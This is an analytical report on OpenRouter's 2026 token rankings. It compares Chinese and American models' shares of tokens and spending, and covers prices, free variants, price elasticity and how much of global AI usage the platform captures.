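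Older data show that long requests can also raise the rankings of American models. Ding and colleagues obtained OpenRouter's daily totals for February to May 2025. A request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 29,500 tokens, compared with 7,900 for a version of DeepSeek V3 and 2,800 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the same number of requests, Claude would have appeared nearly four times as popular as DeepSeek in a token ranking. Claude was a favorite for coding at the time, and long prompts raised its token count, as they may have done for Chinese models in 2026.

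### Differences between tokenizers

Differences between the companies' tokenizers also affect the totals. Each company builds its own vocabulary of words and word fragments, usually from text similar to its models' training data, so a long word may count as one token for one model and three for another.

OpenRouter warns in its data documentation that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable, but it does not correct for the difference or give a conversion rate. No one seems to have published a measurement of how the difference affects its rankings.

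Tokenizers alone could explain the February result only if the Chinese models needed, on average, about 40% more tokens than the American ones for the same text. A gap that large is unlikely for English prose and computer code, which make up most of the traffic, though smaller differences could matter in a close week. In the week of March 30, the Chinese tally was more than four times the American one, so tokenizers could have affected the size of the lead but not which side was ahead.

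## Token volume compared with money spent

Most of the money spent on OpenRouter in February 2026 almost certainly still went to American models, even in the weeks when Chinese models led in tokens. The ranking counts all tokens equally, but at list prices an input token cost about 17 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with MiniMax M2.5.

### List prices in February

The table shows prices per million tokens. Dataconomy reported the prices for three of the models, and Yang reported those for DeepSeek V3.2. The last column shows what an average request from late 2025, with about 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, would cost at these prices.

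| Model | Prompt tokens | Completion tokens | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.10 | 0.22 cents |
| GLM-5 | $0.30 | $2.55 | 0.28 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not given | $0.42 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | 4.0 cents |

An average request to Opus thus cost about 18 times as much as one to M2.5 and 14 times as much as one to GLM-5. Comparing completion prices alone, as Yang does, overstates the gap with M2.5 (23 times) and understates the gap with GLM-5 (10 times). The prompt price matters more for agents, because prompts made up 99% of their tokens in October 2026, according to OpenRouter.

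### Why customers paid less than the list price

Cached text gets the largest discount. On average, OpenRouter's customers pay nearly 8 times as much for an uncached prompt token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for a completion token.

Suppose an agent's request to Opus 4.6 uses 100,000 tokens, of which 95,000 are cached input, 4,000 are new input and 1,000 are the model's answer. Without caching, the request would cost 52 cents. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, it would cost a little over 9 cents, or $0.93 per million tokens, which is less than a fifth of the list price for prompts.

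The prices that Aubakirova and colleagues calculated from actual payments in 2025 reflect these discounts. Customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, about five times the $0.39 they paid for a version of DeepSeek V3.

Open-weight models also have no single price, because several companies can host the same model and compete for customers. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked the listed prices of 421 paid models for 90 days from late August. It counted 732 changes, 97% on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones, and the median change was 21%. Prices may have been steadier in February, but a price quoted for GLM-5 on one day is still a weak basis for estimating what its users paid over a week, and users of free variants paid nothing.

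### Estimates of spending by country

No one seems to have published OpenRouter spending by country for February or March. The closest estimates are for January and April. The January figures come from the Hong Kong brokerage CLSA, which used OpenRouter's data to compare January with September. According to Eastmoney's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), CLSA found that Chinese models had about 65% of tokens in September but only 30% of spending, while American models had 31% of tokens and 70% of spending.

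These shares imply a ratio between the average prices that customers paid:

(70 / 31) ÷ (30 / 65) ≈ 4.9

An American token therefore cost almost five times as much as a Chinese one, which matches CLSA's own statement that Chinese models were about 80% cheaper. Counting all non-Chinese tokens as American would raise the American share from 31% to 35% and lower the ratio to 4.3. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reports that Justin Summerville of OpenRouter said Chinese open models are 60 to 90% cheaper, which corresponds to ratios between 2.5 and 10.

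The April estimate comes from CodeSOTA, which multiplied each company's tokens by an average of its catalog prices. The table adds up CodeSOTA's figures for six Chinese and five American companies.

| Period (2026) | Chinese share of tokens | Chinese share of spending | American share of tokens | American share of spending | Price ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22% | 6% | 65% | 94% | 5.3 | CLSA, in Eastmoney |
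| Four weeks to mid-April | 52% | 22% | 37% | 78% | 5.0 | CodeSOTA |
| September | 65% | 30% | 31% | 70% | 4.9 | CLSA, in Eastmoney |

CodeSOTA's dollar totals are probably much too high. They imply that customers spent about $160 million in four weeks, or $2.1 billion a year, but CLSA put the annual rate at just over $1.5 billion in late September, even after months of rapid growth. The totals are probably too high because catalog prices leave out cache discounts. The spending shares are less affected, since the discounts reduce spending on both Chinese and American models, and the resulting price ratio is close to CLSA's.

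January's ratio of 5.3 is probably the best guide for February. In the week of February 16 to 22, the American models in the top nine processed 2.7 trillion tokens and the Chinese models processed 5.16 trillion. At that ratio, the American models would have accounted for about 73% of the two groups' combined spending with 34% of their tokens. September's ratio gives 72%. In the crossover week, the American share of spending would have been 79%.

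These percentages are only illustrations, because the nine models may not have had average prices. But it is very unlikely that Chinese models led in spending in either week. They would have led only if American tokens had cost less than 1.9 times as much as Chinese tokens in the later week, or less than 1.4 times as much in the crossover week.

Including the lower-ranked models raises the American share further. If American companies' models processed roughly 6 trillion tokens in the crossover week and Chinese companies' models 4.6 trillion, as their April shares suggest, Chinese models received only about 13% of the money spent. As expected, that is between the estimates of 6% for January and 22% for April.

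### The companies behind the national shares

The national averages hide large differences between companies. The table gives CodeSOTA's estimates for the four weeks to mid-April.

| Company | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | $7.95 |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.2% | $5.25 |
| Z.ai | 6.0% | 5.2% | $1.82 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | $1.47 |
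| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | $1.12 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12.7% | 4.6% | $0.77 |
| MiniMax | 9.5% | 2.1% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek | 6.3% | 0.9% | $0.30 |
| StepFun | 4.8% | 0.4% | $0.16 |

Anthropic and OpenAI together had 22% of the tokens and about 70% of the spending. Google's models were cheaper on average than Z.ai's or Xiaomi's, and Google's share of spending was about half its share of tokens. The American lead in spending therefore comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which charge high prices.

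Chinese companies also rank differently by spending than by tokens. In the week to September 27, Z.ai had 10.5% of spending and DeepSeek had 7.1%, although DeepSeek's models processed far more tokens. Moonshot and Tencent had 3.9% each.

Spending on American models grew even as their share of total spending fell. Sina's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026) reports from the same CLSA research that weekly spending on Chinese models grew 27-fold by September and their token volume 67-fold. If their share of spending rose from 6% to 30% during that growth, total spending grew about 5.4-fold and spending on American models roughly quadrupled. Sina adds that the average price of Chinese tokens almost halved, but CLSA's growth figures imply a drop of about 60%.

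### Did low prices cause the shift?

A change in relative prices doesn't explain the growth in use of Chinese models. American tokens cost about five times as much as Chinese ones in January, April and September, while Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 22% to 65%.

The "State of AI" study seems to offer even stronger evidence against price as the cause. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against the average price customers paid, on logarithmic scales, and found an almost flat trend line. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. If that line is extended, a model at a tenth of another's price would have only about 12 to 16% more use. If developers responded that weakly to price, low prices could not have brought Chinese models trillions of tokens.

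But the line compares models of very different quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost five times as much as the DeepSeek V3 version and was used about twice as much, while the much cheaper Qwen 2 7B was used roughly one nine-thousandth as much as Claude. Better models tend to cost more, so their higher quality offsets the effect of their higher prices on use. The line could be flat even if every developer chose the cheapest model that could do the job.

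Suppose a developer needs a model that sorts at least 95% of customer complaints correctly. A cheap model that sorts 85% correctly is unsuitable at any price. When a new version reaches 96%, the developer saves money by moving all of the work to it from a more expensive model. The improvement in quality makes this switch possible, since neither model's price has changed. A comparison across models at one time cannot show this effect.

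Aubakirova and colleagues did not try to establish causes. In December 2025, about two months before the crossover, they predicted that developers would become more sensitive to price as models converged in quality.

A temporary discount is a better test, because the model stays the same while its price falls. OpenAI discounted two models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which stayed at full price. Most of the share Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Nearly a third of the users who tried the discounted models during this period kept using them.

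This is good evidence that price alone can move a lot of work between companies on OpenRouter. It probably overstates the effect of a permanent price cut, since some customers may have run work earlier than planned to get the discount. The test also took place five months after the crossover, when developers had more models of similar quality to choose from.

OpenRouter later published a different measure of elasticity (the percentage increase in use for each 1% fall in price), based on changes in total paid use and average prices over time. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third, and 1.2 in the fourth quarter through November 16. At a value of 1, total spending stays level as prices fall. The "State of AI" line corresponds to a value of about 0.05 to 0.07.

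The later figures probably include much growth that lower prices didn't cause. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the average price fell 84%. Attributing all of that growth to price gives an elasticity of about 2.2. But if new customers and agents would have increased use tenfold at unchanged prices, lower prices account for only a 5.2-fold increase, and the elasticity drops to 0.9. The average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes.

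In the week of January 5, accounts that behaved like agents paid $1.00 per million tokens, while accounts with human patterns of use paid $0.82. By the week of November 9, agents paid $0.12 and people $0.41. More caching can explain part of the agents' drop, but much of it probably came from moving work to cheaper open-weight models. The evidence suggests that the Chinese models released early in 2026 gave agents a cheaper option that was good enough, so both price and quality contributed to the crossover.

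### Which measure matters

Spending is the better measure of what customers value. A developer who pays five times as much for a Claude token must think it worth the difference, at least for that task. Spending also gives less weight to text that an agent sends repeatedly, and differences between tokenizers don't distort it as they do token counts. In 2025, customers paid above-average prices for work in finance, health and academic subjects, but these fields used relatively few tokens, so a ranking by tokens makes such work look minor.

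Spending can understate how much useful work a cheap model does. If two models sort the same number of complaints equally well and one costs a fifth as much as the other, the cheaper one accounts for a sixth of the spending but half of the work. A company that cuts its prices can also lose share of spending while gaining customers.

Neither token volume nor spending measures how well the models do the work. CodeSOTA notes that buyers may be giving too little weight to quality for tasks where mistakes are serious. Its data don't show whether programs that choose cheap models are being efficient or leaving their users to deal with the errors.

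Not all spending on Chinese models goes to China. Michigan Public reports that many American users pay hosting companies for access to these models, so Chinese companies' income was probably smaller than CLSA's 30% figure suggests.

OpenRouter's own finances also show how far token volume and revenue can diverge. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that the company's revenue per token fell about 60% after March because it charged its fee of about 5% on cheaper tokens. The article also says that token volume nearly tripled, which would mean only about 20% more revenue after the 60% drop. But it also reports growth of 29% a month for four months, which would make revenue 2.8 times as large. The estimates may cover different periods, so the 60% is best treated as approximate.

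EconoTimes reports that by November, paid token use had risen 39% from one four-week period to the next while spending stayed flat. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, saw this as a challenge to the common claim that greater use makes up for falling token prices. Closed-weight models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, although open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of November 23.

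American businesses outside OpenRouter were paying less per token too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the average price for customers of the expense company Ramp had fallen from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. CLSA's figures for late September work out to an average of about $0.20 on OpenRouter. Ramp may count tokens differently, but a gap this large suggests that OpenRouter's traffic is unusually cheap, even compared with that of other American businesses. Nolan, also using Ramp's data, found in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American business purchases.

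Token counts are a reasonable basis for saying that Chinese models handled more text. But "overtaking" in a market usually refers to sales, and American models were still well ahead in sales on OpenRouter in February.

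## Whether the Chinese lead lasted

The Chinese lead on OpenRouter lapsed for one week in late February 2026 and probably for two weeks in April. It then lasted from April 27 until at least December 6. New releases and free offers mostly explain the lead in the first week of April, but the autumn lead is much harder to explain that way.

### How free variants work

A free variant is a separate entry in OpenRouter's catalog, with ":free" added to the model's name and a price of zero. According to OpenRouter's documentation, it may accept less text at a time than the paid version. Companies that offer free variants get publicity and sometimes data. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026), the catalog page for an Alibaba model, states that users' prompts and the answers may be used to improve the model.

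OpenRouter limits free use to 20 requests a minute and 50 a day, or 1,000 a day for customers who have bought more than $10 of credit. At Kilo Code's average of about 82,000 tokens per request, an agent making 1,000 requests a day would use about 82 million tokens. If the same limits applied in April, Qwen3.6 Plus needed at least 17,000 accounts to reach its one-day record of 1.4 trillion tokens. That is far more than a handful of heavy users, but a very small share of OpenRouter's millions of customers.

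The table shows the free variants that ranked high that spring. The figures for full calendar weeks come from 宋's *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (2026) and from CCPIT. The other figures come from stored copies of OpenRouter's ranking.

| Week (2026) | Free variant | Maker | Tokens (trillions) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To about February 25 | Trinity Large Preview | Arcee AI (US) | 0.49 | 9 |
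| March 9–15 | Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 1.34 | 2 |
| To about April 1 | Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 1.43 | 2 |
| March 30–April 5 | Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 4.6 | 1 |
| March 30–April 5 | Qwen3.6 Plus Preview | Alibaba | 1.64 | 3 |
| To about April 8 | Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 6.27 | 1 |
| To about April 8 | Step 3.5 Flash | StepFun | 1.25 | 3 |
| To about April 8 | Qwen3.6 Plus Preview | Alibaba | 1.18 | 5 |

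### The lead without free variants

In the week of March 30, the Chinese models in the top nine had 12.96 trillion tokens, compared with 3.03 trillion for the American models. Free variants supplied about three-quarters of that lead. Without the free Qwen3.6 Plus, the Chinese total falls to about 8.4 trillion, and without the Preview, which was also free, it falls to 6.7 trillion. Step 3.5 Flash probably had about 1.3 trillion, and subtracting that too leaves 5.4 trillion, still well above the American total.

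This subtraction also leaves three of the nine places empty. On April 1 the tenth-ranked model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had about 0.7 trillion tokens. If three American models of that size had filled the empty places, the American total would have been about 5.1 trillion, so the Chinese and American totals could have been almost equal in a ranking of paid models alone.

By contrast, in the copy of the ranking that OpenRouter published around February 25, the only free entry in the top ten is Trinity, an American model. Without it, the American total drops from 3.25 to 2.76 trillion tokens and the Chinese lead grows from 1.28 to 1.77 trillion. No copy covers the exact week of the crossover, but Step 3.5 Flash, the most likely Chinese free entry, was below the top ten both before and after it.

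The tokens from MiniMax M2.5's free week in Kilo Code are harder to subtract, because the ranking doesn't label free offers inside other companies' apps. Kilo Code later used about 1 trillion tokens a week. Subtracting that whole amount from the Chinese total for the crossover week leaves 3.1 trillion tokens, against 2.9 trillion for the American models. This is only a rough test, since not all of Kilo Code's tokens went to M2.5.

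American models had also gained from free offers, including the xAI model that consumer apps gave away in late November 2025. *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) reports that xAI, Anthropic and Google held the top nine places in the week of December 1. Some of the American lead before the crossover may therefore have been free traffic.

### The American lead in April

Chinese models had led for five weeks in a row by April 5, but that streak must have ended before the week of April 27, because the streak counts that news outlets published from September to November all start with that week. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that in the week of April 13 to 19, American models in the top nine had 4.91 trillion tokens and Chinese ones had 4.44 trillion. The percentage changes it reported imply that the week before, American models had 4.07 trillion and Chinese models had 5.83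 trillion.

Coinlive called this the first American lead in nearly two months, which fits an earlier lapse in the Chinese lead in the week of February 23. A National Business Daily headline linked from 宋's article also points to that lapse. It reported that Chinese models had passed American ones "again" in the week of March 2, with 4.19 trillion tokens, up 34.9% from only about 3.1 trillion the week before.

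The Chinese tally fell by 8.5 trillion tokens in the two weeks after April 5, mainly because the free models dropped out of the top nine, leaving four Chinese models, all paid. In the seven days to about April 8, the free Qwen3.6 Plus alone had 6.27 trillion tokens, more than the Chinese tally for April 6 to 12, so its traffic must have collapsed within days. This was probably because the free offer ended, though the exact date is unclear. The paid version didn't reach the top nine in the week of April 13, so it had less than a sixth of the free version's peak volume.

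Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also lost most of its traffic, although OpenRouter listed it as a paid model. Its traffic fell from 4.39 trillion tokens on April 1 to 1.76 trillion a week later, and Coinlive's figures imply about 0.6 trillion for April 6 to 12. It then recovered to 1.15 trillion. A free offer in an outside app could explain such a steep drop, as could the arrival of free Qwen models.

Most of the American gain came from the list's limit of nine models. Only four Chinese models were on the list, which left room for five American ones, up from three on April 1. The American models still averaged about 1 trillion tokens each.

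Use of some Chinese models held up. DeepSeek V3.2 processed 1.28 trillion tokens in the week of April 13, slightly more than on April 1, and MiniMax M2.5 had recovered from 0.77 to 1.05 trillion. Even at this low, the Chinese tally was above the 4.12 trillion of the crossover week, but its share of all OpenRouter tokens had dropped from 34% to 22% because the total had grown. According to CNBC figures reported by Park, Chinese models' share among American companies stayed above 30% even in the weeks when American models led the public tally.

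Figures for April 20 to 26 are missing, but the later streak counts imply that Chinese models did not lead that week either. DeepSeek's V4 Flash may have contributed to the new streak, since its preview's version number, 0423, suggests a release on April 23.

### The record from April 27 to December

The later lead was much larger. The August figures below come from 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026). The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and 陈's *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026). Those for early October come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and those for the last three weeks come from 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), Yicai and 刘. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

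| Week (2026) | Week of the streak | Chinese models | American models | Whole platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 3–9 | 15th | 34.3 | 9.2 | 69 |
| September 7–13 | 20th | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
| September 21–27 | 22nd | 62.2 | 14.2 | not given |
| October 5–11 | 24th | 86.7 | 19.0 | 172 |
| November 16–22 | 30th | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |
| November 23–29 | 31st | 165.9 | 18.3 | 252 |
| November 30–December 6 | 32nd | 135.4 | 21.3 | 235 |

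The last two rows count the top ten models, but the November 16 row counts nine. This makes little difference, because the tenth model that week was Chinese and had under 4 trillion tokens.

By August, Chinese models led regardless of which models the tally left out. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶，MiniMax等八款国产模型排名齐跌* added up the top twenty for the week of August 3 and found about 39.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 16.6 trillion for American ones. That is a lead of about 2.4 to 1, down from 3.7 to 1 on the shorter list. Models outside the top twenty had only 13.2 trillion tokens, and even if all of those had gone to American models, the American total would have been just under 30 trillion. In the week of October 5, the leading Chinese models alone had more than half of the platform's tokens, as they did in each of the last three weeks in the table.

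Free variants don't explain the autumn lead either. In copies of the ranking from mid-September and early December, the only free entry in the top ten is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model. It had 4.56 trillion of the American models' 21.8 trillion tokens in the seven days to December 7, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. A Chinese free variant, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, reached 12.6 trillion tokens in late October. Without it, Chinese models still had about 81 trillion tokens in the week of October 19, compared with 22.5 trillion for American models.

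American models' best September week also depended on low prices. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two models OpenAI had discounted in the summer, processed 18.2 trillion of the American models' 21.8 trillion tokens in the week of September 7. Most of the rest probably came from Nemotron, which was free.

The tallies can miss large models whose makers are unknown. In late September an anonymous model called Space Bunny Alpha reached almost 14 trillion tokens in under a week, about as many as all the American models in the tally combined. 陈 reports speculation that MiniMax made it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed this. A smaller anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, had 0.67 trillion tokens in one week in March. The Chinese tally for that week can't have included it, because all the models outside the top three had only 0.56 trillion tokens combined.

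The Chinese lead has become more concentrated in one company, DeepSeek. In the spring, first place passed from one company's new model to another's, but by December 6 DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 had ranked first for seven weeks. In the last of those weeks it had 85.9 trillion tokens, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. DeepSeek's two leading models together had 42.2% of the platform's tokens. Without them, Chinese models would still have led, but by a much smaller margin, about 36 trillion tokens to 21 trillion.

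Tian Feng, a former head of research at the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that DeepSeek's result was especially notable because the company had sharply raised prices for its latest flagship models in mid-August. Chu reports that use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash still grew 60% in the week of October 5. But V4.1 Flash came out after the increase and was very cheap. According to Yicai Global, about 90% of its volume was cached text, at roughly 0.6 cents per million tokens, around 80% below the price of similar models. Its growth is therefore weak evidence of whether customers would accept higher prices.

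A UBS survey offers better evidence that the low prices can last. It found that most Chinese model developers had gross margins of 20% to 40%, so they were not selling below the direct cost of running the models. But gross margins leave out research and training costs, and the published summary doesn't list the companies surveyed.

China's lasting lead was in the amount of text. By number of requests, the two countries were still close in December. 央广网 reports that four Chinese companies had 43.9% of text requests and four American companies had 46.9%. DeepSeek had the largest share, at 30.6%, followed by OpenAI and Google.

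### Whether developers switched or added work

Chinese models' growth on OpenRouter didn't shrink traffic to the rest of the platform. Between the weeks of February 9 and March 30, weekly traffic grew by about 14.9 trillion tokens. The Chinese models in the top nine gained 8.8 trillion, while traffic to all other models rose from about 8 trillion to 14 trillion. The top-nine totals also suggest that developers gave Chinese models new work without taking much from American ones, since the Chinese total tripled from February to early April while the American total stayed near 3 trillion. They are a weaker guide than the platform totals, however, because the nine-model limit distorts the American total. Some developers may still have moved work away from American models while others added more, and new customers who would once have chosen Claude may have chosen a Chinese model instead.

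The free Qwen models added 6.2 trillion tokens in the week of March 30, but the platform's total grew by only 4.3 trillion and the Chinese tally by 3.1 trillion, so the other Chinese models in the tally lost about 3.1 trillion between them. The American tally barely changed. At least some developers seem to have switched from a cheap Chinese model to a free one, with little effect on the leading American models.

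Most of the free traffic that disappeared does not seem to have moved to paid models on OpenRouter. The platform's weekly total fell from 27 to 20.6 trillion tokens by the week of April 13, a drop almost equal to the volume of the two Qwen models. Much of the lost traffic was probably work that people ran only because it was free, though some may have moved to Alibaba's own service.

Growth over the whole year also suggests that customers added work. OpenRouter handled about 1.1 billion text requests a week in late 2025 and 8.16 billion a year later, more than seven times as many. Weekly tokens rose about 38-fold over roughly the same period, so the average request became about five times as long. Switching between models could not have produced this much growth by itself, although customers who moved to OpenRouter from other services could account for part of it.

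### Earlier evidence on substitution

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied the same question a year before the crossover. It used OpenRouter's daily token counts for 249 models from January 11 to April 11, 2025, to examine what happened to competing models after three releases.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet quickly took traffic from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew past all the comparison models without a matching decline in any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly displacing others, although the version in the study was free and had usage limits. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Gemini models, the initial jump leveled off within a few weeks.

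Fradkin concludes that some new models replace close relatives while others expand the market. The free Qwen models in 2026 seem to have done some of both. But Fradkin's method can easily miss substitution because daily traffic on OpenRouter rose about fivefold during the study. A competitor could lose customers to a new model and still show no decline. Fradkin also has to assume that a release doesn't draw people to OpenRouter from elsewhere. If it does, apparent market growth may be traffic that used to go directly to a model's maker.

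The study also found that popular apps used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in the coding agents Cline and Roo Code, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and DeepSeek also had substantial use. The chat apps SillyTavern and Shapes Inc had different mixes. These figures show that an app can add a Chinese model without dropping Claude, but they cover whole apps, so they don't show whether one developer uses three models or three developers use one each.

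### How long users stay with a model

The length of a country's lead doesn't show whether customers who try its cheap models keep using them. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they first used each model and measured how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of whom were still active in the fifth month.

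The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect. It suggests that some users have a job no earlier model could do, build their software around the first model that can, and then have little reason to leave. People who arrive later, when several models can do the job, switch more easily. This is plausible, but without the prompts the study could not check which jobs had become possible. The early users may instead have been more committed developers.

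No early group of DeepSeek users stayed in large numbers, but some people left and came back. Among those who started with DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the active share rose again around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had tried alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited their work better. Prices or problems with another service could also have brought them back. The active share also counts a user who sends one request in a month the same as one who sends thousands.

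No comparable figures seem to exist for the Chinese models of 2026, so their token totals are a rough substitute. DeepSeek's V4 Flash preview still processed 4.3 trillion tokens a week in mid-September, almost five months after its apparent release. MiniMax M3.1 Flash kept a smaller share of its users. Between late October and early December, its free variant dropped out of the top ten, while its paid variant grew from 1.5 to 4.6 trillion tokens a week. Even if all of that growth came from former users of the free variant, it replaced only about a quarter of the free traffic.

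## How much of the world's AI use OpenRouter sees

OpenRouter handled 20.4 trillion tokens in the week of March 16, 2026, or about 2.9 trillion a day. The totals that China's government, Google and OpenAI reported that spring add up to roughly 267 trillion a day, more than 90 times as much, even without ChatGPT, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenRouter handled at most about 1% of the world's AI use by tokens, at or below the low end of TBPN Digest's unsourced estimate of 1–2%. A sample that small can still be accurate if the rest of the world's use is similar.

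### The channels OpenRouter leaves out

Direct sales by model makers are the largest part of developers' AI use that OpenRouter misses. Google's and OpenAI's own APIs together handled about 45 trillion tokens a day that spring, 15 times OpenRouter's traffic. Leaving out direct sales mostly understates the use of American models outside China. It also understates the use of Chinese models inside China, because ByteDance, Alibaba and others sell their models through their own clouds.

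Many large companies get their models from Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud platform, where they already rent computers. OpenRouter's rankings omit this use. The platforms offer some Chinese open-weight models, but their main attractions are American models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so the rankings probably understate the use of American models.

Chat apps are the largest gap in OpenRouter's data by number of people. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in its March funding announcement. This omission, too, understates the use of American models in most of the world and of Chinese models in China.

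Coding dominates OpenRouter's traffic, but programmers who subscribe to Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex normally send their requests straight to the maker. OpenAI counted over 2 million weekly Codex users in late March. The 43 developers in the TraceLab logs averaged about 5 million tokens a day with these two tools. Those developers were probably heavy users, but if Codex users averaged only a fifth as much, Codex would have handled about 2 trillion tokens a day, nearly three-quarters as many as OpenRouter handled. Both tools are American, so OpenRouter probably understates American models' share of coding work by a lot.

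OpenRouter doesn't count use of models on private machines. This is the one gap that probably makes its rankings understate the use of Chinese models in every country, since nobody can download Claude or the main GPT models. Yang describes Chinese insurers, manufacturers and government offices installing open models on their own equipment, and Airbnb does something similar with Qwen on American servers. Counting this use would also raise the totals for some American models, including Google's Gemma.

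### China's national count

China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, publishes the largest single figure. Zhu reports in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* that the agency's director, Liu Liehong, put average use at over 140 trillion tokens a day in the first weeks of March, about 48 times OpenRouter's traffic. The figure covers use inside China, not use of Chinese models, so the comparison indicates scale but not market share.

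ByteDance accounts for most of the Chinese total, though the figures are hard to reconcile. TechNode (2026) reported in April that ByteDance's Doubao models passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March, double the level three months earlier. The national count was 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Subtracting ByteDance would leave 40 trillion for the rest of China in December and only 20 trillion in March, but such a fall is unlikely when AI use was booming.

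The dates may explain this. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) put ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, above 100 trillion on March 25. ByteDance may have reached 120 trillion only at the end of the month, whereas Liu gave an average for the weeks before March 24. If ByteDance averaged about 100 trillion in those weeks, the rest of China stayed at 40 trillion.

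An earlier estimate by the research firm IDC put ByteDance's share lower. *Doubao usage surges past 30 trillion tokens* (KrASIA, 2025) reports IDC's estimate that ByteDance's Volcano Engine handled 49.2% of token processing in China's cloud market in the first half of 2025. ByteDance may have gained share since then. The national count may also include ByteDance's own apps, which a cloud market estimate would normally leave out.

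Much of ByteDance's volume comes from video. Yang writes that one AI-generated video can take tens of millions of tokens. At 10 million each, a million videos would take 10 trillion tokens, more than three times what OpenRouter handled in a day. OpenRouter's ranking is almost entirely text, so the factor of 48 overstates how much more text China processes. But even without ByteDance, China used roughly 7 to 14 times as many tokens as OpenRouter handled.

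The government's annual and daily figures are hard to reconcile. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that total from an official survey, along with a rise in daily use from over 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. The annual total averages 58 trillion a day. Steady growth from 1 to 100 trillion would average about 50 trillion, and exponential growth would average much less. Either use jumped early in the year or the annual and daily figures count different things.

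The agency also has some reason to prefer a large number, because Liu presents token use as an indicator of how much value the AI industry can create. The deputy head of a state research institute was still citing the March figure in July (TechNode, 2026), so there may be no newer one.

### What the large companies disclose

Google and OpenAI report tokens per minute, which the table converts to trillions per day. The "latest" column is empty where no later total seems to be public.

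| Company and coverage | Nearest to March 2026 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google, customers' direct API use | 23 (first quarter) | 46 (October) |
| Google, all products | about 105 (May) | – |
| OpenAI, API | 21.6 (late March) | – |
| Microsoft, Foundry API | 1.4 or 2.8 (mid-2025) | – |
| ByteDance, Doubao models | 120 (March) | 180 (June) |
| OpenRouter | 2.9 (March 16–22) | 33.6 (November 30–December 6) |

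Google's first-quarter figure of more than 16 billion tokens a minute comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives nearly 32 billion a minute for October. All of Google's products together processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026). API customers accounted for only about a quarter of that. Much of the rest presumably came from Google's own services, such as the AI-written answers in its search results, and some may have come from its employees.

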